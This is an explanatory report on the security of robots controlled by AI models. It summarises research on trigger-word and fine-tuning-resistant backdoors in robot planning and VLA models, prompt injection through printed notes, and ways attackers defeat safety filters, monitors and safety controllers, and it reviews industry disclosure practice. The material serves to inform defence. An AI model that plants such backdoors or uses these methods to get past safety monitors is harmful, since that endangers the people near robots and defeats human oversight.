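The attack also searches for trigger words that work especially well and can plant up to 20 of them. This makes the attack harder to detect, because many existing defences look for a single word with an unusually strong link to one bad output. In a simulated household, one invented word led to a harmful plan every time. The team also demonstrated the attack on a real mobile robot in a laboratory. An attacker would still have to get a trigger word into a request, for example by saying it to the robot.

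*PROTEA* (2026), from the same university, describes a defence for robots whose planner may already be compromised. Before the robot acts, a second language model judges the plan. The simplest version gives the judge the whole plan and a description of the scene, and another version filters the description first. The full method checks one action at a time and keeps a record of how each action would change the scene. The record matters because a dangerous plan can consist of ordinary steps. Picking up a knife is normal in a kitchen, and the judge may detect the danger only if the record shows that the robot is holding the knife when it reaches for someone's hand.

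Checking every action in a ten-step plan takes about ten judgements, and the robot may have to wait for them. The judge can also make mistakes, especially if the scene description is wrong or contains malicious text. The method also needs a readable plan, which a VLA model may never produce.

VLA models can also contain backdoors. Many robot developers download a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning mostly erased the backdoor from an older attack called BadVLA. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning.

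The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured which parts changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They then planted the backdoor only in the image and language parts, with everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers. Finally, they fine-tuned the model again on clean data, as a customer would.

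| Test after clean fine-tuning | New backdoor | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| SimplerEnv (simulated) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

These percentages measure how much the trigger reduces the robot's success, with a deduction if the backdoor also reduces success when the trigger is absent. For example, in one group of simulated tasks, a clean model succeeded 96.2% of the time with the trigger object in view, and the model with the backdoor succeeded 2.0% of the time. Without the object, the clean model succeeded 96.9% of the time and the model with the backdoor 95.6%. The score is (1 − 2.0 ÷ 96.2) × (95.6 ÷ 96.9), or 96.6%. It measures whether the robot failed its task, not whether it performed the exact action the attacker had chosen.

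Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss such a backdoor. Without a trigger, the altered model succeeded 95.0% of the time on the LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.4% for a normal model. Zhou and colleagues also report that the backdoor withstood standard defences. *ATAAT* (2026) similarly explains that backdoors can last because fine-tuning mainly changes the parameters that a new task uses, so a backdoor stored in rarely used ones stays almost intact.

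Since a backdoor can survive both testing and fine-tuning, developers also need to know a model's provenance, meaning where it came from. They can record who trained it, what data they used, and every later change, and use digital signatures to detect a swapped file. But many developers build on models whose training data they can't inspect. Provenance also doesn't prove that a model is clean, because the records and signature will still be valid if the supplier is the attacker or has unknowingly used poisoned data.

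### How do these attacks compare with ordinary software flaws?

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Can the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, such as UniPwn | A connection to the robot or its cloud | Up to full control, which may last | Usually, with an update |
| Printed note | A place in the camera's view | A wrong action, mostly while the note is visible | Only in part, or by giving up reading |
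| Adversarial patch | A place in the camera's view and access to the model or a similar one | Mainly failed tasks | Blurring and compression barely help |
| Backdoor | Influence over training, then a chance to present the trigger | Failed tasks or a harmful plan | Yes, by replacing the model, if someone finds the backdoor |

A printed note requires the least skill, but its effect is hard to predict. One of the notes in the sorting experiment succeeded in 89% of trials on GPT-4o and 3% on Qwen. An exploit for a software flaw is usually more consistent across robots running the same software version. A note can only lead the planner to misuse actions that the robot's software already offers, while an intruder who uses an exploit to gain root access may be able to command the motors directly and turn off the checks on the planner.

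Software flaws can also allow attacks on the model. Azdoufal changed the Eiliko robot's memory and instructions through the maker's cloud, which had much the same effect as prompt injection but didn't require anyone to be near the robot.

The experiments on notes, patches and backdoors all took place in laboratories or simulations, but strangers have hijacked robot vacuums in people's homes through cloud accounts. Liu and colleagues collected 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar systems controlled by AI models, and 61 studies of defences, up to August 2026. They caution that the number of papers reflects researchers' interest, not how often attacks happen.

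The lack of known cases may partly reflect how people use robots today. Most humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and many of these may never act on a sign by themselves. That will change as more robots plan their own work in shops and homes. For now, makers have good reason to fix ordinary software flaws first, because those flaws give attackers more control and usually have known remedies. Prompt injection is probably the next priority, since an attacker may need only written instructions on a sheet of paper.

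## Can safety systems stop a compromised robot from hurting people?

Safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits can protect people from a factory arm or wheeled robot that an attacker has taken over, as long as those functions don't rely on a computer the attacker controls. Two-legged robots are harder to make safe because cutting their power makes them fall.

### Safety functions and the faults they guard against

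Industrial robots commonly have these safety functions:

| Safety function | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops the robot when a person presses a button | Someone noticing the danger in time |
| Protective stop | Stops the robot when a sensor detects a person, such as a light curtain across an opening | The sensor and its link to the motors |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows the robot as a person approaches | A correct distance measurement |
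| Power and force limiting | Caps how hard the robot can push or strike | Correct limits and correct data about the arm and its load |

Engineers sort robot stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the robot and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brakes it but leaves the power on. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by AI models, emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, except on machines that would be more dangerous without power.

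Engineers judge a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) give an example from Siemens, their employer. A safety-rated controller reads an emergency stop button and opens two switches that cut power to the motors. Siemens calculates that the whole chain has about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,500 years of continuous use.

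That figure covers random faults, such as worn contacts and failing electronics. An attacker causes failures on purpose and can choose the worst moment. Duplicate parts also help less against attacks. Ding and colleagues cautiously assume that 10% of dangerous failures disable both parts of a pair, but if both run the same software, one exploit could disable both every time.

Safety messages have a similar weakness. In the system that Ding and colleagues built, each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, a short number computed from the message to detect accidental damage. Computing the checksum takes no secret key, so an attacker who knows the format and can get onto the network may be able to forge a message with a valid checksum.

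### Why a two-legged robot can't just switch off

Most machines are safe when they are off. If the power is cut, a factory arm brakes and stays where it is, and a wheeled robot stays upright. A walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto someone. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than twice the kinetic energy of AGIBOT's 185 kg G2 moving at full speed.

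A humanoid's safe state is usually standing still, which requires working sensors, motors and balancing software. The usual methods of certifying machines assume that a stopped machine stays safe without power, a mismatch that Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap".

Researchers built a test work cell in which a Unitree G1 carries small cubes between two workstations. If someone crosses a light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sends a stop message by radio. The G1 then halts and keeps its balance. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the equipment outside the robot, but not for the halt itself, which depends on Unitree's balancing software and a computer without a safety rating.

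The halt can also go wrong in ways that don't affect an ordinary machine. If the message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish its step before it can stand still. If it stops too abruptly, it may topple. The halt took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and the whole response took up to about 1.1 seconds.

The standard calculation for placing a light curtain uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, so a person could cover nearly 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds. The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. The 1.1-second figure is based on a normal radio delay. With the longest delay the system allows before treating the connection as lost, the response would take nearly 1.3 seconds and the person could cover about 2 metres. If the robot is walking towards the person, the distance between them has to be even larger.

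When Ding and colleagues interrupted the G1's connection in four ways, three times each, the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds every time. Someone who jams the radio could therefore stop the robot's work but probably not make it fall. An attacker with root access to the G1's ordinary Linux computer is a bigger problem, because the program that receives the stop message runs there and the attacker could probably make it ignore the message. The trials did not include such an attack.

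Attackers may also be able to topple a legged robot without root access. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which small, carefully timed errors in a robot dog's motion-sensor readings made it fall in 87% of trials, despite its fallback controls.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes borrowing the "minimum risk condition" from car safety. A self-driving car with a fault should pull over rather than switch off in the middle of the road. On a humanoid, a trained monitor would predict whether the robot can still stop safely and trigger a stop before it's too late. Ding and colleagues point out that these predictions don't provide the failure rate that certification requires. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the robot's other software, an intruder may also be able to switch it off.

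*Physical AI* describes a "fallback ladder", a ranked list of responses that excludes any relying on a failed part. A humanoid might first try to stand still, then kneel, and cut its power only if neither works. The order may need to change during an attack, because standing still and kneeling both depend on software that the intruder may control. If a hacked humanoid is swinging its arms at someone, cutting its power and letting it fall may do less harm than leaving it on. Makers should therefore probably keep a physical power switch like the G2's, even on robots that fall without power, and teach people to stand clear when they use it.

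### How a safety filter limits speed

A safety filter is software between the controller and the motors that changes the controller's commands as little as needed to keep the robot within set limits. It works the same way whether the commands come from a hand-written program or a VLA model, so it could protect people from a learned controller that nobody can fully check.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, describe several designs, including one based on a control barrier function. This is a formula that measures how close the robot is to breaking a limit. For a minimum distance from a person, it can be as simple as

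φ = d_min − d

where d is the current distance and d_min is the minimum. As long as the person is further away than the minimum, φ is negative. The filter then requires

dφ/dt ≤ −λφ

The left side is how fast φ is rising, and λ is a rate constant that an engineer chooses. Because d_min is fixed, φ rises exactly as fast as the distance shrinks. The rule therefore limits v, the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other:

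v ≤ λ(d − d_min)

Among all the commands that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for.

Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 metres, the person is standing 0.8 metres away and the rate constant is 2 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 metres a second. If the controller commands 1 metre a second, the filter reduces it to 0.6. At a distance of 0.6 metres the limit falls to 0.2 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres it reaches zero.

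If an attacker changes the minimum distance to 0.1 metres, the speed limit at 0.8 metres becomes 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4 metres a second. The filter then passes on the controller's request for 1 metre a second unchanged. It reports no violation, because φ is −0.7, which is below zero. An operator who checks only whether the filter is running and whether it has reported errors would see nothing wrong.

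Changing other values can have similar effects:

| What the attacker changes | Approach speed allowed at 0.8 m | Closest distance allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 m/s | 0.5 m |
| Minimum distance, from 0.5 m to 0.1 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.1 m |
| Distance reading, so that it is 0.4 m too high | 1.4 m/s | 0.1 m |
| Rate constant, from 2 to 5 per second | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m, if the robot can brake hard enough |

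The false distance reading has the same effect as the lower minimum, so locking the settings isn't enough if an attacker can fool the sensor. With the higher rate constant, the filter still enforces a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, but the robot may be unable to brake hard enough to keep it. To stay within the speed limit as the distance shrinks, the robot has to slow down at a rate of λ × v. This rate is 1.2 metres per second squared with the original settings but 7.5 with the higher constant, about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity. A walking robot that brakes this hard would probably fall.

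The example also assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres a second to stay within the original limit, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it.

### Collisions caused by ordinary requests

Bao and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an attacker may not have to change any settings. In their example, a hospital robot is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water as well. The robot fits the new task in before finishing the old one. Both tasks are safe by themselves, but the detour can leave the robot's arm in a position or at a speed where the filter can't prevent a collision on the way to the original goal. Unlike prompt injection, the attack doesn't need to mislead a model, because the robot should accept the request.

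The filters fail when the correction they require is too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, the arm's momentum carries it into the obstacle before it can turn away. If it is too strong, the joints can't deliver it, and the filter finds no command that satisfies its rule. As researchers gradually increased the required correction in one simulation, the attack stopped working, then started working again. This happened because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, and the two could not move away equally fast.

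Most of the tested filters also plan only the next movement, so a command that avoids a collision now can leave the robot in a position with no safe next movement.

The team tested seven types of filter in SPARK, a simulator and benchmark for humanoid safety. With a single obstacle, they found a successful attack on every type. They then repeated one randomly chosen case for each type on a real G1, and the same failures occurred. In one of these tests, the G1 reached its goal without touching the obstacle when it went directly, but hit the obstacle after the extra stop.

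In more complex simulated scenes, a search program found 3,277 successful attacks, 1.86 times the 1,760 found by random guessing with the same number of attempts. Random guesses succeeded 35% of the time, but the team had kept only scenes in which it already knew an attack was possible, so that rate doesn't show how often ordinary requests are dangerous. A success could also mean that the robot got stuck without hitting anything.

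The study doesn't show how common such scenes are in real buildings. The attacker also has to know the filter and its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's current task. An attacker could learn the settings by buying the same model of robot, but would have to watch the place where the robot works to learn the rest. The tests on the real robot used only its upper body and stationary obstacles, and left out errors in the robot's perception. Bao and colleagues add that the tested filters aren't yet part of the standard software on humanoids, so makers still have time to fix them.

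The simplest proposed remedy is to stop users from inserting new tasks into the robot's planned schedule. This makes the robot less flexible, and a hospital might want exceptions for urgent requests, but it doesn't require a new kind of filter. Another proposal is to adjust the filter's settings for each task and environment, but there is no general method for finding the right values. A monitor could stop the robot after a collision, but stopping may make a humanoid fall. A filter that looks ahead and keeps a safe way out available would be a more complete solution, but building one for humanoids remains an open research problem.

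### A factory arm with a false display

Attacks on safety equipment predate humanoids. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took full control of an ABB factory arm's main computer over the network. They changed a setting that determines how strongly one joint corrects its position, which made the arm stray from its path by less than 2 millimetres, enough to ruin some products. An attacker could also change speed limits and brake timing.

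A second attack targeted the person beside the robot. The researchers altered the software of the hand-held control unit so that its screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An attacker could have started the arm at any moment, and a worker who trusted the screen might have stepped into the cage.

The emergency stop would probably still have worked, because its button was wired to a safety board made mostly of relays and simple chips, which users could not reprogram. But a worker who believes the motors are off has no reason to press the button, and may not have time once the arm moves.

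ABB's YuMi, a robot that works beside people without a cage, had less protection. Workers switched it between manual and automatic mode on a screen instead of with a physical key. The researchers concluded from its software that an attacker could change the mode without the worker's knowledge, but they had no YuMi to test this on.

The ABB controller stored users' passwords in a form that anyone who could read the file could easily decode. ABB responded to this finding that the design was intentional, because the login system was meant more to prevent mistakes than to keep out intruders. Such a system can stop a colleague from changing the wrong setting by accident, but not an attacker who can read the file.

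ABB later fixed or mitigated the flaws. Quarta and colleagues recommended digital signatures on safety settings and a wired switch that a worker must use before any critical mode change. They tested only one type of controller and avoided experiments that might have destroyed the arm. For the most damaging changes, they relied on a technician's judgement of what would have happened.

### Triton: an attack on a plant's safety controllers

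Chemical plants and refineries have separate safety controllers that shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. In 2017, attackers installed malware, now known as Triton, on such controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the office network to the plant's control network and then to the safety system.

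The attackers gained complete remote control of the safety controllers, but their software contained errors. Several controllers detected a problem and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators then discovered the intrusion. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the attack caused two emergency shutdowns. The indictment it describes alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute helped design Triton so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing normal.

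The controllers had a physical key switch that should have helped protect them. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, explains that the attackers needed access to the safety network and the switch set to "PROGRAM". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, citing the security firm Dragos, reports that someone had left the switch in that position, and that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network against recommended practice.

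The controller's key lock could prevent Triton from being installed, but turning the key back afterwards would not have removed the attackers. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes a US government analysis which found that Triton, once installed, could change the controller's memory and run new code in any key position.

The plant avoided the worst outcome partly because it could shut down when its controllers detected a fault. A walking humanoid may have no equally safe response when its safety controller detects one.

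### A separate, simple and locked safety controller

These cases support a common design rule: put the most important safety functions on a separate, simple controller, and lock its settings.

| Part of the rule | What it could mean on a robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | The controller has its own processor and its own connection to the motor power. The robot's other software can ask it to stop the robot but can't cancel a stop. | Triton's attackers reached the safety system through other networks |
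| Simple | It performs a few fixed tasks, such as limiting speed and cutting power, so engineers can check all of its code. | ABB's relay board had no software that a user could change |
| Locked | Changing a limit requires a physical key and a valid signature, and the robot shows a warning while the key is in place. | Triton's installation required a switch that someone had left in the wrong position |

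In the safety filter example, this controller would store the 0.5 metre minimum. An intruder with root access to the main computer could try to lower it to 0.1 metres, but the controller would reject the change. The main computer could raise the minimum, because a stricter limit is usually safe. The controller would also need its own distance sensor, or at least a way to check the main computer's readings. Otherwise, the intruder could report that the person is further away than they really are.

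The FBI also recommends one-way gateways, which let a safety system send out data but not receive any. A robot could use one to send its safety records to the maker. Updates would then need another route, such as a technician with a key.

The lock shouldn't be so inconvenient that people leave it open. When Quarta and colleagues surveyed 20 robot specialists, 60% said they had to customise their robots' safety measures. A maker could allow such changes within a fixed range and have the lock close automatically after a few minutes.

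A humanoid's safety controller is hard to keep simple, because the robot has to balance to stop safely, and balancing software is complex. A maker could let the simple controller limit the speed and force of the arms, leave balancing to the main computer, and keep the power switch as a last resort. This would prevent some attacks, such as a fast punch, but an intruder could still make the robot fall.

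Even a perfect safety controller can't prevent every injury. It enforces limits on speed, force and distance, but a robot can obey all of them and still hurt someone, for example by handing a patient the wrong medicine or slowly pushing a hot pan off a table. The attacks Bao and colleagues found also used requests that broke no rule. If a supplier has tampered with the controller before delivery, its lock also protects the attacker's changes.

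An attacker can also misuse the safety functions. Someone could repeatedly trigger protective stops, keeping a robot from working until frustrated staff disable the sensor. A sudden stop on stairs could make a humanoid fall. Until engineers can certify that a humanoid will stop without losing its balance, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting its walking speed to what its balancing software can recover from, and physically protecting people in case it falls.

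## Why is security so often added after robots are sold?

Incentives and staffing explain the delay better than a lack of known solutions does, because most of the software flaws in Unitree's robots and the Vision 60 have remedies that other industries have used for years. Buyers can rarely tell how secure a robot is, and other people bear part of the harm when its security fails. Unitree, the maker with the best-documented record, opened a mailbox for security reports only in May 2025, about nine years after its founding. Code and habits from research laboratories also contributed, but they account for fewer of the known flaws.

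### Code from the laboratory

According to INCIBE's record of the UniPwn flaw, all of Unitree's models run firmware derived from the software of MIT Cheetah, a series of four-legged research robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ROS, the forerunner of ROS 2, also began as a research tool. Its developers wanted laboratories to share code and get robots moving quickly. It had no built-in way to check which programs could join a robot's network, which was reasonable for a robot kept in a locked laboratory.

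A shared code base helps explain how one error could appear in four Unitree models, but not why the error was made. The MIT Cheetah software mainly makes a robot walk, and a research robot has little need for Bluetooth set-up from a customer's phone. AHA! locates the faulty script in Unitree's own network module, so Unitree probably wrote the vulnerable part itself, for a product it meant to sell. ROS 2 has also had optional security features for years, so the old design doesn't excuse makers that still ship ROS 2 without authentication, as Ghost Robotics did with the Vision 60.

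Developers' need for open access better explains some flaws, such as the one Laflamme expects to remain on the education version of the Go2. But a login could limit that access to the owner.

Closing a computer to customers doesn't necessarily keep attackers out either. The Hacker News reports that both of Laflamme's attacks on the G1 EDU gained root access to the computer Unitree reserves for its own motion program. Closed software also makes it harder for owners to protect themselves. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum.

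### Software that expires before the robot does

Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 ran a version of ROS 2 released in June 2020. Support for that version ended a year before Unitree introduced the robot in May 2024, so the software was probably out of date from the first day of sales. The robot's DDS software dated from about 2022 and was at least three releases behind. Its operating system was Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux whose standard support ended in May 2025.

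Makers fall behind on software updates partly because each layer of software depends on the one below it. The main chip's manufacturer supplies drivers for particular versions of Linux, and each ROS 2 release targets particular versions of Ubuntu. Moving to a newer ROS 2 can therefore mean replacing the operating system and the drivers as well. The maker then has to test the robot's balance again, because a small change in timing could make it fall. This work is easy to put off repeatedly, a few months at a time.

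Robots can also outlast the support for their software. A long-term release of ROS 2 gets five years of support. If a maker starts with a brand-new release, spends two years developing a robot and sells it for another two, the last buyer gets one year of supported software. If that buyer keeps the robot for six years, the software will be unsupported for the last five unless the maker upgrades it.

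However, the best-known break-ins, UniPwn and UniBLEed, exploited Unitree's own code rather than a known flaw in the old ROS 2 release. Old components still become more dangerous over time, because public catalogues keep adding flaws that nobody will fix in the unsupported version.

### Who pays, and who gets hurt

Robot makers compete on price and on how quickly they release new models. Unitree's handling of UniPwn fits this explanation. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025), the researchers' own account, dates Unitree's last substantial reply to 20 July 2025. In it, the company wrote that fixing the G1's flaws would require a redesign "taking quarters or years". Five days later, Unitree began advertising a new humanoid, the R1.

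*Cybersecurity AI*, which Makris and Finisterre co-wrote, lists the R1 among the robots with the same Bluetooth flaw, but INCIBE's record does not. If the paper is right, Unitree released another vulnerable model more than two months after the researchers first contacted the company. It's unclear how much technical detail Unitree had by then, because the two sides were still arguing over the terms of disclosure.

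Price competition can't be the whole explanation. The Vision 60, a robot for armed forces, also lacked basic authentication, and its buyers presumably care about more than a low price.

More generally, buyers can't easily see how secure a robot is. They can compare speed, battery life and price, but they can't tell from a brochure whether every unit shares the same key. A maker that spends more on security therefore has trouble charging more for it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that many users of Unitree's robots are probably unaware of the risks. Warning them may not help either. Makris said the researchers tried to alert the Nottinghamshire police before publishing UniPwn, but the police ignored them.

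The maker also bears only part of the harm from an attack. A hijacked robot may film hospital patients, injure a visitor or give an intruder a way into the hospital's network, and none of these people chose the robot. A maker that considers only its own finances will add a protection if

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the protection prevents an attack, H is the total harm the attack would cause, s is the share of that harm the maker bears, and C is the cost of the protection.

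In an invented example, a maker could protect 10,000 robots for $20 each, or $200,000 in total. The protection has a 10% chance of preventing an attack that would cause $5 million of harm, so on average it saves society $500,000, more than twice its cost. But if only 20% of the harm would fall on the maker, through refunds and lost sales, the maker saves only $100,000 on average and loses money by adding the protection. The maker gains only if its share of the harm exceeds 40%. Fines, lawsuits and recalls can raise that share, and so can buyers who refuse to buy insecure robots.

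### Safety engineers came first

Makers of factory robots have employed safety engineers for decades, because a powerful arm can injure the worker beside it even without a network connection. Security became important only when companies connected the arms to networks. ABB's view of logins as a protection against mistakes reflects the older focus on safety.

Little is publicly known about how many security staff humanoid makers employ. The best evidence, both old and recent, comes from people who have tried to report flaws. An earlier review of robot security, cited by Mayoral-Vilches, found that makers' slow responses left flaws open for several years on average.

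| Flaws | First report to the maker | Publication | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Still missing from updates on 7 October 2025 |
| The Go2's two program flaws | 29 October 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 24 February 2026, though probably not for one flaw on the education version |
| UniBLEed | About May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud in July 2026, robot software on 1 September |
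| Vision 60, first three | Not public | 17 October 2025 | None reported at publication |
| Vision 60, next three | Not public | 27 July 2026 | None reported at publication |

### How Unitree learned to answer

The security firm DARKNAVY says it reported a flaw to Unitree in 2022 and got no response. In May 2025, Finisterre emailed the company about UniPwn at 13 addresses, including sales, marketing and personnel. Unitree mentioned a possible bounty programme straight away and created its security mailbox two weeks later. It turned down the researchers' offer to demonstrate the attack in person and their request to borrow a robot. Around June, it advertised a security job.

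Makris and Finisterre's account is partly inconsistent. They complain in their summary that Unitree gave no acknowledgement and no schedule for repairs, but their own list of dates includes the July message, which gave an acknowledgement and a vague schedule of "quarters or years". Their approach may not have helped. They titled their first email a "first, and last attempt" to report a flaw, and later used the same conversation to press Unitree about its use of MIT Cheetah code. Still, a company that sells robots to the public should be able to handle an angry email about a serious flaw.

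Unitree promised on 29 September to release its fixes soon, but AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates still didn't fix UniPwn. Unitree may not have released them yet. INCIBE's record lists the robot dogs' firmware as vulnerable up to version 1.1.8, and version 1.1.11 was available by 30 October. Unitree may therefore have fixed in weeks what it had expected to take quarters or years, or the record may stop at 1.1.8 only because nobody tested later versions.

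By then Unitree had become much more responsive. Laflamme asked on 29 October 2025 how to report the Go2 flaws and got a reply a day later. Unitree's team had reproduced both attacks by 18 November, and the company opened an official reporting programme the next day. The researchers had given Unitree a private link to their report, but a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently by mistake. Laflamme praised Unitree's team but described it as "stretched extremely thin".

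For both the Go2 flaws and UniPwn, about four months passed between the researchers' first contact with Unitree and publication. Unitree released a fix for one of the Go2 flaws two days before Laflamme published, but UniPwn's researchers had given up on getting a fix privately. Paganini reports that on 6 August 2026, Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 of the bounty for the G1 work, three weeks before that work was published.

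Publicity seems to have sped up this change. The US Congress noticed UniPwn within days, and Unitree was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, when a reputation for insecure robots could cost it money. But Unitree had created the mailbox, advertised the job and promised a reporting site before UniPwn became public, so private pressure had already had some effect.

A company's reputation for hostility to security reports can persist after it starts accepting them. In late February 2026, the same week that Laflamme's praise appeared, AHA! published Makris's discovery about Unitree's firmware protection without contacting the company first, citing its "past hostility" to such reports. Unitree had opened its reporting programme three months earlier. The company learned of the flaw at the same time as any attacker, without the head start that researchers usually give.

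Less is known about Ghost Robotics. INCIBE published the first three flaws in the company's Vision 60 robot in October 2025 and three more in July 2026. Two researchers helped find flaws in both sets. Neither advisory records when anyone contacted the company or what it replied. Ghost Robotics may have ignored the reports, worked on repairs, or privately fixed customers' robots, but the advisories identify no update for owners to install.

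### What changed three older industries

Industrial plants often use the same controllers for 20 years or more. Their operators long relied on isolation, so many controllers executed any command they received. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, got into an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick, and damaged its centrifuges. Mayoral-Vilches credits this attack with reshaping how industrial control systems are protected. The Triton attack of 2017 showed that attackers could reach even the separate safety controllers.

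The industry now handles reports more professionally, but its repairs are still slow. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) describes a flaw in CODESYS Control, software that many manufacturers build into their controllers. The flaw lets anyone who can reach a controller's programming interface run code on it. The firm Limes Security reported its findings in July 2026 through a German organisation that coordinates such reports. In early December, 13 of the 26 affected products had a fixed version, and the developer planned to fix the other 13 later that month.

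After CODESYS releases a new version, each manufacturer that has built the software into a device may have to test the fix and pass it on, and each plant has to find a time to stop its machines and install it. More than 10 million compatible controllers are in use, though not all of them are necessarily vulnerable. The affected products include software for safety controllers, but nobody has shown that the flaw can defeat a certified safety function.

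Robot makers also depend on shared parts, so a flaw in DDS software or a chip driver can affect many brands at once. Finisterre had to write to a sales department, but CODESYS had an established route for reports, and the researchers are withholding details of the attack until most users have the fix.

Car security improved without a criminal attack. In July 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. Academic researchers had taken over a car remotely in 2011, with much less effect, partly because they hadn't named the model. In the Jeep's case, the safety regulator also treated the flaw as a defect, so Fiat Chrysler had to pay for the repair, which raised its share of the harm in the formula above. Even so, binding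 security rules didn't apply to new car models in the European Union until 2022.

Makers of home devices had less reason to change. In 2016 a program called Mirai searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, and logged in to them with about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. It took over hundreds of thousands of devices and used them to flood other companies' servers with traffic. One such attack made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. The hacked cameras usually kept working, so their owners were unlikely to complain to the maker, and the victims weren't the maker's customers.

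Change came mainly through laws against shared default passwords, which took effect in California in 2020 and in the UK in 2024. Progress is still uneven. In May 2026, ten years after Mirai, Yarbo's yard robots all had the same root password.

The Jeep demonstration was probably effective more because of the recall than because of the frightening video. A hacked humanoid can injure people, as a hacked car can, and DARKNAVY's videos of a hijacked G1 were also vivid. But Unitree offered a fix for the unencrypted remote control only in its next generation of hardware, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to fix cars it had already sold.

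### The case for waiting

Robot makers can argue that they still have time to add security. They shipped roughly 51,000 to 56,000 humanoids between January 2025 and September 2026, about 4% of the number of vehicles in the Jeep recall. In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches noted that even the most successful companies used only small numbers of humanoids, in carefully controlled pilot projects, and that wide use in workplaces and public spaces might still be a decade away. A supervisor in a pilot project can often notice odd behaviour and switch the robot off.

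Open platforms also help researchers find flaws. Laflamme and Ruikai began their work on the Go2 with tools from RoboVerse, a community that studies and modifies Unitree's robots. If Unitree had locked the robot down completely, the flaw might have stayed hidden longer and been just as dangerous. There are also few publicly recorded attacks on robots by criminals, apart from the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums.

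Makers can also cite *Cybersecurity AI*, which praises the security of Unitree's G1. For example, the robot generates new passwords each time it starts and ties part of its encryption to each unit's hardware. Unitree had clearly invested in security before the criticism of 2025.

These arguments are better reasons to keep the risk in proportion than to delay security work. The pilot projects described in 2025 are no longer typical, because humanoid shipments have grown several times over and more of them now work in parks and shops. Some early mistakes, such as choosing a radio that can't encrypt commands, are also impossible to fix later.

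Much of the G1's elaborate encryption protects configuration files, which mainly keeps competitors and curious owners from learning how the robot works. It did not stop a stranger from gaining root access over Bluetooth. If the G1 had the best security the researchers had seen in a robot, the average robot's security was presumably worse.

The absence of known attacks also depends on how much effort an attack takes. Criminals could usually make more money by attacking office computers than by spending weeks on an unfamiliar robot, but AI has begun to change this.

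### Less time to repair

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of disclosure, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this time further. For more than a year afterwards, AI's clearest effect was on fixing flaws. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* described the NCSC's advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. By September 2026 software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

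That changed in the autumn. On 24 November NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with automated hacking tools originally built to test defences. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that people using one of the tools, ARTEX, had targeted several sectors, including manufacturing and healthcare, where robots work.

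Neither warning mentions robots, and the FBI didn't name any victims. The tools are also a bigger threat to makers' cloud services and online control pages than to Bluetooth setup.

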